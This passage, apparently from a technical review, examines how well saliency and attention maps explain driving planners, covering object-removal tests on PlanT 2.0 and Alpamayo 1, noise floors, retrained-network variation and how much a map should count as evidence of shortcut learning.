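Atrey and colleagues did measure behaviour in a test with Amidar, a maze game. The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's rewards dropped by different amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were only 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency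 maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need to be tested with experiments.

### An early filter for steering networks

Two years earlier, Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, had used a removal test to filter a steering network's attention map. Their network has PilotNet's five convolutional layers and the same output, 1/r, but it also gives each of 200 image positions an attention weight. They sampled 500 points from the attention map, with more where attention was higher, and grouped them into blobs. They then blacked out one blob at a time in the camera image and dropped the blobs that didn't affect the steering prediction.

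On two sets of driving video from California, covering a blob with a black patch had no effect for 62% and 58% of the blobs. A black patch is an unnatural edit that can disturb a network by itself, yet most of these patches made no difference. The evidence for the remaining blobs is less certain, because the patch itself could have caused the effect. Kim and Canny also don't say how large a change had to be to count as an effect.

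The filter can only delete blobs, so it can't recover a cue that the attention map missed. It can also delete too much. If the network can steer by either lane line, the filter may delete both from the map.

### Attention and removal on PlanT 2.0

Removing an object is much cleaner when the network's input is a list of objects. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) give this as a reason for using an object-based planner in *PlanT 2.0*. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used that planner for the most direct test so far of whether a driving planner's attention identifies the objects that affect its plan.

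Lusvarghi and Gozalvez generated more than 80,000 scenes in two towns of the CARLA simulator. For each scene, they ran PlanT 2.0 on the full list of objects, then deleted each object in turn and recorded the changes in planned speed and path. But PlanT 2.0's plan also depends on the order of the objects in the list, which has no meaning on the road. They therefore measured how much the plan changes when only the order does, and used the 99th percentile of those changes as the noise floor, which was 2.0 m/s for speed and 1.5 m for the path.

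An object's relevance is

R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m),

where Δv is the absolute change in planned speed and ADE is the average displacement of the path. The object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1. For example, if deleting a slow car raises the planned speed from 6 to 11 m/s and moves the path by 0.3 m, R is the larger of 2.5 and 0.2, so the car is relevant.

They compared these results with the last-layer, summed and rollout versions of PlanT 2.0's attention scores. To decide which objects the attention scores marked, they ranked the objects from highest to lowest score and found the first score that was more than β times the next. They counted every object above that drop as marked, or none if there was no such drop.

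Recall is the share of relevant objects that the method marks, and precision is the share of marked objects that are relevant. The last layer alone had the worst recall and precision at every β. Summing had the best recall, and rollout had the best precision. The table gives the results for summing, with recall at β = 1.1 and precision at β = 2.0, where each was highest.

| Scene | Precision, one marked object | Precision, two marked objects | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects |
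|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 27.9% | 25.8% | 98.3% | no such scenes |
| Several lanes, straight | 25.1% | 18.5% | 90.5% | 48.6% |
| Single lane, intersection | 52.0% | 49.4% | 85.5% | 48.1% |
| Several lanes, intersection | 50.9% | 47.3% | 85.3% | 47.6% |

On simple roads, attention nearly always highlights the object that matters to the plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest this is because the network learned from a rule-based driver that adjusts its speed to the vehicle directly ahead. In one of their intersection scenes, attention highlights the car in front, which is leaving the junction and doesn't affect the plan, but not another car that is crossing the planned path.

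Much of the low recall for two relevant objects, about 48%, may come from the cutoff rule. Suppose four objects have attention scores of 40, 36, 12 and 10. With β = 2.0, the first large enough drop comes after the second object, so the rule marks two. With β = 1.1, the drop from 40 to 36 is enough, so it marks only one. When the rule marks only one object in a scene with two relevant objects, recall can't exceed 50%. If it marked one object in all of these scenes, that object was relevant in 95% to 97% of them. Counting how many of the two highest-scored objects were relevant would be a fairer test of the ranking.

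The low precision is harder to justify. At β = 2.0, a single marked object has more than twice the attention of the next one, yet on single-lane straights, removing it changed the plan by more than the noise floor in only 27.9% of cases. The paper attributes this to attention tending to fall on the car ahead even when that car's speed doesn't require the planner to react.

Some of these errors probably come from scenes in which no object was relevant. A method that always marks its top-ranked object would be wrong in all of those scenes, however good its ranking. If 30% of the scenes contained a relevant object, its precision could not exceed 30%. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez don't report the share of scenes with a relevant object, so we can't tell from their precision figures whether a method ranks objects badly or is unable to indicate that none matter. Either problem would mislead an engineer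 who took the highlighted car as the reason for the plan.

### Why the original PlanT results looked better

Renz and colleagues had reported much better results for attention on the original PlanT. In their test, a rule-based driver that saw only the vehicle with the highest attention score kept 96.82% of its normal driving score, compared with 29.13% when it saw only the nearest vehicle.

But this test measures whether the vehicle affects the rule-based driver, not whether it affects PlanT. PlanT had learned to imitate that driver, so it isn't surprising that the two weight vehicles similarly.

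The test barely penalizes the errors that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez counted. The rule-based driver brakes for one vehicle at a time, so missing a second one has little effect on the result. Showing the driver an irrelevant car on a clear road carries no penalty, but the removal test counts it as a false alarm. The networks, scenes and training data also differ, but the results are compatible. The object with the most attention is usually a good choice when some object matters, but attention is much worse at showing when none does.

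Renz and colleagues also evaluated a second planner, PlanCNN, which sees the same scene as an image from above. They ranked its vehicles by deleting each one and measuring how far the waypoints moved. With this ranking, the rule-based driver kept 82.83% of its score, less than with PlanT's attention. The two rankings explain different networks, so this result doesn't show that attention is a better method than removal. PlanCNN may have relied on vehicles that were less relevant to driving. A fair comparison would have ranked PlanT's vehicles by removal too.

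### Removing objects from camera images

Removing an object from the input of a network that uses cameras requires editing the image. *What Do They See?* does this for Alpamayo 1, an NVIDIA model that combines a language model with a trajectory generator. The researchers took the frame with the most detected objects from each of 210 scenes in nuScenes, a public dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore. They used an image generator to paint plausible background over one object at a time, which produced 3,062 edited images.

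Alpamayo 1 samples several possible paths for each image, so the test measured how far their average moved after an object was removed. Removing a bus moved the average path by a mean of 0.66 m, a traffic light by 0.48 m, a person by 0.46 m and a car by 0.35 m.

Removing red lights shifted the planned path much more than removing green ones (0.76 m against 0.23 m), and the end of the path moved by 2.24 m against 0.67 m. This is roughly what one would hope for, since removing a red light can give a waiting car a reason to go, while removing a green one often leaves the plan unchanged. But the software could assign a colour to only 119 of the 531 lights, and scenes with red lights also differ from scenes with green ones in other ways, such as the car's speed.

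Changing the traffic light's colour within one scene avoids this problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in CARLA in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, using a different network that receives the light's state as a separate input. When they changed the colour from green to red, the car braked before the stop line.

Removing larger objects also had larger effects on Alpamayo 1. The object with the greatest effect in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, the next 13,932, and those ranked below fifth fewer than 5,000. This may be because large objects are often close, and close objects should matter more. However, a larger edit changes more of the image and gives the generator more chances to leave traces. The study doesn't separate these explanations, which would require painting patches of the same size over empty road, as Yang, Huang and colleagues did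 in their pedestrian experiment.

Some of the influential objects seem irrelevant to driving. In one scene, a tennis racket had the largest effect, and a pedestrian who had already crossed the road had a larger effect than one stepping into the car's path. Fire hydrants had the second-highest average effect of any class, 0.54 m, though there were only 17. If the tennis racket's effect was real, a saliency map that marked it would be right, even though it would look absurd.

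### How much of the ranking is sampling noise?

The researchers ran the Alpamayo 1 experiment three times with different random seeds. According to their table, 39.7% of the objects in a scene's top three stayed in the top three. The paper's text gives this figure as 14.6%, but the table lists 14.6% as the share that kept exactly the same rank. Across all objects, only 5.7% kept their rank.

The study's conclusion is that the model rarely relies on a single object and responds more to the scene as a whole. This could be true, since a pedestrian on a crossing and two red lights are all reasons for the car to stop, and deleting any one of them may have only a small effect. But sampling noise would also shuffle the ranking, and the study reports no noise floor for an unedited image.

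For example, suppose the model samples eight paths per image, and the average position of each path varies with a standard deviation of 1 m. The difference between two eight-path means then has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, so two independent runs on the same unedited image would differ by about 0.4 m on average. That is more than the measured effect of removing a typical car. Using the same random seed for the original and edited images should reduce this noise, but a small edit can still change how the model uses the random numbers.

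Noise of this size easily reverses a ranking. If two objects have true effects of 0.5 m and 0.4 m, and each measurement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, they come out in the wrong order 36% of the time.

The ranking isn't pure noise, though. In a scene with 15 objects, about the average, an object that reached the top three by chance would be there again in one further run 20% of the time, and in both further runs 4% of the time. It's unclear from the table whether the 39.7% counts repeats in one further run or in both, but it is well above either chance rate.

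The researchers also found that removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases. About half of removals would do this even if they moved the path in random directions, so the result is weaker support than it appears for the researchers' view that the model isn't simply following the most safety-critical object.

They also report that the most influential object in a scene has an effect 2.43 standard deviations above the scene's average, and interpret this as disproportionate influence. But the largest of 15 random numbers can easily be that far above their average if the distribution is skewed, with many small values and a few large ones. The measured effects are skewed in this way. For cars, half of the effects are between 0.05 and 0.39 m, but the largest is 7.78 m.

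A better experiment would rerun each unedited image with many seeds, then repeat the removals with more sampled paths. If the top three became stable, that would mean sampling noise was the main problem. If many objects still had small and similar effects, the researchers' explanation would be more convincing. Removing several objects at once would test that explanation more directly, because redundant cues should have a much larger effect together than individually.

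### Objects that hide each other's effect

Removing objects one at a time can give the wrong answer even without noise. If either of two objects is enough to cause the same plan, removing just one leaves the plan unchanged, so the test misses both causes. For this reason, *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling*, an earlier paper by Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and a colleague, adds each object to an empty road instead. The later PlanT 2.0 study went back to removal, so some of the objects it counts as false alarms may have been real causes.

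Redundancy could matter even on a single-lane road. Suppose the car is following two slow vehicles. If the experimenter deletes the nearer one, the other is still only a few metres further on, so the planner raises its planned speed by only 1.5 m/s. That is below the noise floor of 2.0 m/s, so the nearer vehicle counts as irrelevant even though the car is following it, and precision falls if attention marks it. Queues like this might explain part of the 27.9%, and the study could check this by also testing each object alone.

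Adding objects one at a time would miss a car in the left lane that matters only because a slow lorry blocks the right lane. An engineer should run both the addition and removal tests, and treat an object as irrelevant only if neither changes the plan.

The car's recent motion can also carry information about a removed object. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) deletes the object mentioned in a driving model's written reasoning but keeps the record of the car's recent movement. If the car has already slowed down for a cyclist, that record still shows the braking after the cyclist is removed. The model may therefore continue to plan a low speed, which would make the cyclist's measured effect too small. Li and colleagues show that motion input can strongly affect driving. When they fixed the speed input at zero,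 their car crept forward as if it were just setting off, and when they fixed it at 10 m/s, the car accelerated.

### What takes the object's place

The effect of removing an input also depends on what else the network receives. Li and colleagues set each of their network's inputs to zero during simulated driving. The driving score was 95.30 with all inputs and 94.86 without the list of obstacles, and they conclude that the list is insignificant for planning. But the network also receives features from its cameras and laser scanner, which show the same obstacles. Without these features, the score dropped to 51.66. The experiment shows that the network doesn't need the list, but its plans may still depend on the obstacles.

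Li and colleagues also tested two navigation inputs, the detailed route and a target point further ahead. Setting the route to zero cut the driving score to 20.64, and setting the target point to zero cut it to 32.64, so each looks essential. But when they replaced only one of them with a different route or target point, the car's behaviour hardly changed. It followed the new directions only when they changed both. Removing an input and replacing it can therefore give different results about how much it matters, and a saliency map can't match both.

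Deleting a box from PlanT 2.0's list leaves a fairly natural input, because real scenes contain different numbers of vehicles. Removing an object from a camera image is harder. The image generator in *What Do They See?* avoids leaving an obvious black patch, but it has to fill in the background without information about what was behind the object. If it replaces a lorry with a clear lane, the planner may respond to the generated lane.

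That study also blanked every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image. Blanking the other cameras simplifies the experiment and ensures that a removed object isn't still visible in another view. But it also means the effects were measured on a model that had lost most of its view. With its side cameras working, the model might rely less on a car in the front image, or detect a cyclist who changes the plan completely, so the results can't serve directly as a reference for saliency maps from normal operation.

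*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* divides the effect of removing an object by the effect of blanking the cameras, which makes it easier to compare models that differ in how strongly they react to images. If removing a cyclist moves the path by 0.4 m and blanking the cameras moves it by 2 m, the ratio is 0.2. A noise floor is still needed, because the 0.4 m shift might be within the range of random variation.

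### Small effects and longer drives

A high noise floor protects against false discoveries but hides small reactions. Suppose PlanT 2.0 slows from 50 to 44 km/h because a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. The change is 1.7 m/s, so R is 0.83 and the pedestrian counts as irrelevant. But a careful driver might also slow down this much, and few people would call the pedestrian irrelevant.

The noise in PlanT 2.0 comes from the order in which objects are listed, so averaging over many orders should reduce it. If the errors are independent, averaging over 25 random orders would cut the noise to about a fifth but take 25 times as much computation. Another option is to disable the deleted object's entry and leave every other object in its original place in the list.

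Each of the two thresholds also lets through 1% of the changes caused by order alone, so up to 2% of irrelevant objects could count as relevant. In a scene with 20 irrelevant objects, that would be up to 0.4 objects on average. The problem was probably smaller in practice, at least on simple roads, because no single-lane straight scene in the study had more than one relevant object.

These thresholds apply to a single moment, but small differences add up over a drive. If removing an object raises the car's speed by 1 m/s for five seconds, the car travels 5 m further, which could decide whether it reaches a junction before another vehicle. Conversely, a large change in one frame may hardly matter if the planner corrects it in the next.

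Deleting the object for a whole simulated drive, with the planner controlling the car, is useful for finding out whether the object affected the trip. Atrey and colleagues did something similar in Amidar, where they followed the agent's rewards for 1,000 time steps after changing the score. But the drives with and without the object soon diverge. The car reaches different places at different times, other drivers react to it, and the final difference includes all these indirect effects. A saliency map for one frame is a narrower claim, so the single-frame test is the better reference for it, provided that the experimenter repeats the test over many consecutive frames.

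### Methods still to be compared

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested only the three ways of combining attention. They excluded methods that need gradients because the extra computing time makes them less suitable for running while the car is driving. Nobody appears to have used object removal and a measured noise floor to check the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM or VisualBackProp on a driving planner, although VisualBackProp's maps have been used on PilotNet since 2016. *What Do They See?* extracts attention weights from Alpamayo 1 but doesn't report how well they match the effects of removing objects.

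The closest published comparison is the masking test by Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues. It included three gradient-based methods, but the networks it tested don't plan a path.

It would be unfair to rank perturbation methods against gradients on this test alone. Yang and colleagues score image regions by covering them and measuring how far the path moves, which is almost the same measurement as the reference. Good agreement would mainly show that covering a region with a fixed value has about the same effect as properly deleting the object, which is useful to know for a camera network.

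PlanT 2.0 would be a convenient model to start with because, with 12 objects, an experimenter can compute exact Shapley values from the 4,096 possible combinations. These include every case of removing or adding a single object. Gradients are just as easy to compute, but they measure the effect of moving a car slightly, which can be large even when deleting the car has little effect. Integrated gradients needs a baseline that represents "no car". Setting all of a car's numbers to zero doesn't provide one, because in the original PlanT's input format the zeros would describe a stationary car of no size at the same position as the planner's own vehicle.

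## Do retrained networks that drive equally well give the same maps?

Removing an object tests the map of one network. Retraining the same design on the same data from different random starting weights may produce a network that drives just as well but gives different maps. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers of text, tables and small images. One study uses real driving scenes, but its models receive symbolic descriptions instead of camera images. Nobody appears to have compared maps across retrained steering or planning networks.

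### Why equally good networks can differ

Many models can fit the same data about equally well while relying on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001. The Rashomon set contains every model f whose loss L(f) is at most L* + ε, where L* is the best model's loss and ε is a small tolerance.

Driving data make such sets likely because cues often occur together. Suppose a network brakes with strength w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the lead car's brake light and x₂ is a red signal. In every training scene, either both are on and the driver brakes fully, or both are off and the driver doesn't brake. Any weights that add up to 1 fit these scenes perfectly. Because the two inputs are always equal, gradient training changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays fixed. Starting weights of 0.4 and −0.2 end at 0.8 and 0.2, while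 −0.1 and 0.3 end at 0.3 and 0.7.

Both networks have zero training error, and their gradient maps, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), are both correct. If the lead car brakes at a green light, the first network brakes at 0.8 and the second at 0.3.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that, given a two-class classifier, one can construct another that assigns the same labels everywhere but has unrelated gradients, except close to the boundary between the classes. On a real credit dataset, retrained networks of similar accuracy shared fewer than two of their five most important features on average.

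The theorem doesn't apply directly to steering, because a steering network outputs a number instead of a label. If two steering networks gave exactly the same output for an image and for every slightly altered copy of it, their gradients would be equal too. But networks with nearly equal outputs can have very different gradients. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(1000x) to a network's output changes the steering by at most 0.001, but it can change the gradient with respect to x by as much as 1.

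### Checking that the networks drive equally well

The same driving network can perform very differently from one training run to the next. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) trained an imitation network, CILRS, 12 times with different seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. Its success rate in dense simulated traffic could change by up to 42%. Starting part of the network from weights trained on ImageNet photographs reduced the variation from 23% to 4% on empty roads, but only to 38% in dense traffic. *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (2020) found that the best of five CILRS runs had twice the average success rate of the worst. It would not be surprising if those two runs gave different maps, since one network drove better than the other.

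Some researchers now repeat training when they evaluate driving networks, but they compare scores rather than saliency maps. *NativeDrive* (2026) repeats one of its experiments with three training seeds. *MOVER* (2026) also uses three seeds, with 220 simulated routes for each, and warns against interpreting differences of a few millimetres in path error between models trained only once.

Two networks with equal average scores can still plan different paths in the same scene. If one brakes and the other swerves, their maps should probably differ. A fair comparison therefore needs frames in which both networks have nearly the same plan.

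### Noise that looks like a different network

A map can also change when the network stays the same. The Meaningful Perturbation method searches for an informative mask over the image, and *SAM* (2020) shows that starting the search from a different random mask changes the final map.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) studied this noise in the same framework as the differences between maps when one method is applied to different networks and when different methods are applied to one network. They recomputed each map ten times. For networks that classify breast tumours from 30 measurements, the average distance between two KernelSHAP maps of the same case was about 83,000 with 25 samples, the default in the software they used, and 0.21 with 125. The distance was probably so large with 25 samples because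 KernelSHAP had to estimate 30 scores from them. Some networks needed up to twelve times as many samples or steps as others for a stable map, so a setting that works for one network may be too low after retraining.

Maps can also vary between runs of the same network if the planner samples its paths, as Alpamayo 1 does. If the planner passes a parked van on the left in one run and stops behind it in the next, the maps explain two different plans, so a difference between them could be correct even though the weights haven't changed.

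### Changing one source of randomness at a time

The most detailed study of training randomness is by Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They varied the starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. On each dataset, they trained 100 networks for each of these sources of randomness, keeping the other two fixed, and 100 more with all three varying. They used small fully connected networks on three tabular datasets and the classifier ResNet-20 on two image datasets, but no driving networks.

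The table gives the mean accuracy and its standard deviation for two of the datasets, ISOLET (measurements of spoken letters) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Each network trained on 32 examples at a time.

| What varied | ISOLET | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 86.2% ± 1.6 | 86.7% ± 0.3 |
| Data order | 86.4% ± 1.2 | 86.6% ± 0.3 |
| Dropout | 86.3% ± 0.9 | 86.8% ± 0.3 |
| All three | 86.4% ± 1.5 | 86.7% ± 0.4 |

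On the tabular data, changing the starting weights spread the accuracies most widely, so fewer networks came close to the best one. As a rough estimate, if the ISOLET accuracies are normally distributed, about a quarter of 100 networks would be within three points of the best with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with about four fifths with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

Apicella and colleagues then compared maps from the near-optimal networks, using the gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. They used only pairs of networks that gave the same input the same label, and measured the top-k overlap for the highest-scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features. They present the overlaps in graphs, without a table of values. On the tabular data, varying the starting weights produced fewer near-optimal networks than varying the data order or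 dropout, but the maps from those networks generally overlapped least. The number of near-optimal networks is therefore a poor guide to how much their maps will differ.

The same pattern was weaker on images. The paper suggests two explanations. The more convincing one is that image networks learn similar early features whatever their starting weights, but this is untested because no dataset was used with both designs. The other is that chance agreement is more likely on images, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 map contains about 307 values. However, two random maps share 10% of their top tenth on average, however many values they contain.

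None of the four methods draws random samples, so sampling noise can't explain the low overlap. Fine ripples in the output could lower the overlap between gradient maps, but the occlusion maps, which measure actual changes in the output, showed a similar pattern. This makes it fairly likely that some of the networks relied on different features, though Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap alone doesn't prove this.

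Müller and colleagues had earlier varied only the starting weights, with 100 networks for each of three tabular datasets and 20 for news text. The networks they kept were within five percentage points of the best in accuracy and had nearly identical output probabilities, but their top features differed strongly in nearly all cases. None of these were driving networks either.

### Evidence from driving scenes

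The study closest to driving is *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025). It used 2,131 scenes from nuScenes. Each scene was represented as a graph of the spatial relations between the car and the objects around it over five frames, such as "close" or "approaching". The models predicted the car's action from 12 options, such as steering left slowly. The researchers selected 100 boosted-tree models and 32 graph neural networks, each within 5% of the best of its type, and ranked the features of the relevant object by SHAP score.

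Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all the models rank the features identically, averaged 0.32 for the trees and 0.07 for the graph networks. With m models and no ties, the average Spearman correlation between pairs of models is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which gives about 0.31 for the trees and 0.04 for the graph networks. The rankings from two graph networks were therefore almost unrelated on average.

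Agreement looked better among models that had identified the right object, with a W of 0.40 for the trees and 0.14 for the graph networks. Part of this improvement could be an artefact, because unrelated rankings from m models give an average W of 1/m. If only seven graph networks were right about a scene, W would be about 0.14 by chance. Spieker and colleagues don't report how many models were right in each scene.

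The low overall agreement may also make the practical problem look worse than it is. Many of the 42 to 45 features probably carry almost the same information, such as an object's distance in two consecutive frames, and models can divide importance among them differently. Agreement was better on the most influential features, with a kappa of 0.6 to 0.9, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Spieker and colleagues suggest leaving out objects in future work to test whether the models have equally valid reasons or have learned accidental correlations.

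Grouping pixels or features may make comparisons more stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that individual maps vary between training runs of image classifiers, but finds that correlations between scores for whole image regions stay stable. For driving, this is a reason to compare scores for whole objects over many frames.

### Separating the causes on a driving network

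An engineer can combine repeated maps with object removal to find out why two maps differ:

1. Train at least five networks with different starting weights and data orders. Keep those that drive equally well on the same routes, and choose frames in which they plan nearly the same path.
2. For each network, fix the path to explain and recompute the map with new random seeds for the attribution method. This measures the method's noise.
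3. If the planner samples its paths, keep the method's seed fixed and sample new paths. This measures how much the map changes with the plan.
4. Compare the maps between networks. Only differences larger than those in steps 2 and 3 suggest that the networks themselves differ.
5. Remove the same objects from the same frames for every network, and compare the changes in the plan with each network's noise floor.

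Suppose three retrained networks all plan to stop behind a lead car at a red signal, with a parked van at the roadside. In the invented results below, each cell gives an object's share of the map, then how much the planned speed rises when the experimenter removes that object. Repeated maps of one network differ by at most 0.02, and the noise floor for speed changes is 0.5 m/s.

| Object | Network A | Network B | Network C |
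|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car | 0.60 / 4.0 m/s | 0.25 / 3.9 m/s | 0.10 / 0.2 m/s |
| Red signal | 0.30 / 0.3 m/s | 0.15 / 0.2 m/s | 0.70 / 4.1 m/s |
| Parked van | 0.10 / 0.1 m/s | 0.60 / 0.1 m/s | 0.20 / 0.1 m/s |

The maps of A and B differ, but the removal effects agree. Both networks stop for the lead car, so B's map is wrong if it is taken to show that the van caused the stop. If it is a gradient map, it may still correctly show how B responds to small movements of the van, which the engineer could test directly.

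A and C differ in both their maps and their effects. C stops for the signal and would drive towards the lead car if a truck hid the signal. A would speed up towards a red signal if the lead car weren't there. A's map has a rank correlation of −0.5 with both B's and C's, so the maps alone aren't enough to tell a harmless difference from a dangerous one.

If neither removal changes a network's plan, the engineer should also add each object alone to an empty road, in case either one is enough to produce that plan.

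Similar maps don't prove that the retrained networks rely on the same things, since the method may just highlight edges in the image. Choosing the method whose maps change least between networks would therefore favour methods that don't depend on the weights.

### When an update replaces the network

Müller and colleagues warn against reusing one model's explanation for another in critical settings, however similar their performance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. Even if a map correctly shows that version 1 of a driving network relies on cyclists when it brakes, version 2 may rely on something else. If an engineer tests several retrained copies of version 1 and they all rely on cyclists, the engineer has better reason to expect the same of version 2, but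 still has to test it.

Networks that behave identically on some jobs can still rank their input features differently and perform differently when given more jobs. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 small networks to drive a simulated taxi on a grid. They verified that 82 of them behaved identically in every situation they could reach while completing five jobs, but many of the 82 ranked the input features differently. When five of these networks were given seven jobs, their probabilities of finishing were 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94. The study doesn't test whether the feature rankings could have predicted which networks would fail.

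Retraining many copies is useful for testing a claim about the design or the training data, such as "networks trained on this dataset learn to brake for roadside signs". Suppose 20% of retrained networks learn that shortcut. There would be a 33% chance that none of five copies had it, and an engineer would need 14 copies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. To find out whether the network in the car has the shortcut, the engineer only needs to test that network. Rerunning a fixed set of removal scenes for every release would take much less computing than retraining.

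Combining networks can make the maps more stable. Black and colleagues found that ensembles roughly doubled the agreement between attributions on average. But an ensemble's map explains the ensemble, so it applies to the car only if the whole ensemble drives the car. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing an averaged map together with its variation across networks, or with how often each feature ranked among the top k. An engineer could then see when an apparently clear average combines two groups of networks that rely on different objects.

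### The TuringPAI comparison

*TuringPAI*, a report by the carmaker XPeng, shows how developers currently compare maps of two similar models. One variant of its driving model passes the full set of visual features to its language model, and the other passes a compressed set. Their average errors in predicting the driver's path are within 1.2% of each other. In simulation, however, the compressed variant's penalty for changing lanes without a gap in traffic is 11.1% higher, and its penalty for taking wrong routes is 6.6% lower.

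XPeng's researchers compare the two variants' integrated gradients maps by eye in seven scenes. They find that both variants highlight broadly similar objects and that the compressed variant's maps tend to be more concentrated on them. The report cites the study by Adebayo and colleagues but describes no randomization tests, repeated training or object removal. The more concentrated maps could therefore come from the compression or from ordinary variation between training runs.

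Training each variant three times would give six pairs of networks with the same design and nine pairs with different designs. If maps from the same design were no more alike than maps from different designs, there would be little reason to attribute differences between the maps to the compression. This test would require a lot of compute, since training the shared vision-language model alone took about 11,500 GPU-hours. Repeating only the driving stage would require less, but it would probably understate the variation because every run would start from the same trained weights.

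A removal test would need no retraining. One could paint out the road user that the compressed variant's maps marked more strongly and check whether either variant's plan depended on that person.

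## How much should a saliency map count as evidence?

Heatmaps like XPeng's give an engineer some information even before anyone retrains a network or removes an object. How much they give depends on what share of networks with a shortcut the attribution method flags and what share of sound networks it flags by mistake. Planted-cue trials could measure both rates, but nobody appears to have published them for a driving network, so the numbers in the next example are invented.

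### From error rates to a probability

Suppose an engineer decides in advance to flag a network if more than a fifth of its saliency map's mass falls on objects that give no reason to brake. In planted-cue trials, the method flags 70% of the networks with a shortcut and 20% of those without one. Before looking at any map, the engineer estimates a 10% chance that the network being tested has a shortcut.

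Out of 1,000 such networks, 100 have a shortcut, and the method flags 70 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 sound networks. Only 70 of the 250 flagged networks have a shortcut, so a flag raises the chance from 10% to 28%. Of the 750 networks with clean maps, 30 have a shortcut, so a clean map lowers the chance to 4%. The general rule is

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false alarm rate).

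Here the odds are 1/9 × 0.7/0.2 = 0.39, which is a probability of 28%. A clean map multiplies the prior odds by 0.3/0.8, the miss rate divided by the share of sound networks that get clean maps.

A flagged network is still more likely to be sound than not. The 4% is low mostly because the starting figure was only 10%. The table shows how the results change under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance after a flag | Chance after a clean map |
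|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 28% | 4% |
| Method detects only 30% of real shortcuts | 14% | 9% |
| False alarms on 40% of sound networks | 16% | 5% |
| Both of these changes | 8% | 11% |
| Shortcut in 50% of networks | 78% | 27% |

The detection rate could easily be lower in practice, because planted cues tend to be obvious objects, while real shortcuts can be as subtle as PilotNet's distorted lampposts. Busy streets could also raise the false alarm rate, because they contain more irrelevant objects for the map to mark. If both happen, a flag becomes slight evidence that the network is sound.

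Small trials leave the rates uncertain even when the cues are realistic. If the 70% and 20% came from 20 networks of each kind, their 95% confidence intervals would run from about 48% to 86% and from 8% to 42%. Combining the least favourable ends of both intervals, and then the most favourable ends, gives a range of 11% to 54% for the chance after a flag and 2% to 9% for the chance after a clean map.

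If nobody has measured how often a method flags networks with a shortcut and how often it flags sound ones, its map has no definite weight as evidence. In the worst case that Bilodeau and colleagues proved possible, a method that flagged 70% of networks with a shortcut would also flag 70% of sound ones, and the chance that the network has a shortcut would stay at 10% whatever the map looked like. Passing a randomization test doesn't establish either rate.

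### Shortcuts nobody was looking for

The calculation also assumes that the engineer would recognize a shortcut on the map. The experiments on this all used classifiers, and they suggest that people recognize a shortcut much more easily when they already suspect that particular shortcut.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They paired each cue with only one class. Their networks classified hand X-rays by bone age, knee X-rays, or photographs of dogs by breed. To check whether a network used a cue, they added it to images the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if it reclassified more than 85% of those images into the cue's class, and as sound if it reclassified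 fewer than 10% for every cue and every class.

The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images matched a reference map that marks only the tag, measured by SSIM.

| Method | Bone age, network uses tag | Bone age, sound network | Dog breeds, network uses tag | Dog breeds, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
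| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The sound networks ignored the tag, but their maps also resembled the tag-only reference. On dog breeds, the plain gradient's maps matched that reference better for the sound network than for the one that used the tag. Guided backpropagation had the highest score in every column, so it was the best at finding a real dependence but also the most likely to suggest a false one. With the blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even though the researchers knew what to look for.

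Adebayo and colleagues imitated an unknown cue by comparing the two networks' maps of images that did not contain the cue. They concluded that the maps would not alert an engineer. Their measurement doesn't settle this. The maps did differ (the gradient's SSIM on bone age was only 0.37), and without a comparison between two sound networks, we can't tell how much of the difference is ordinary variation from training. The practical problem is still real, because a faithful map can't mark a tag that isn't in the image.

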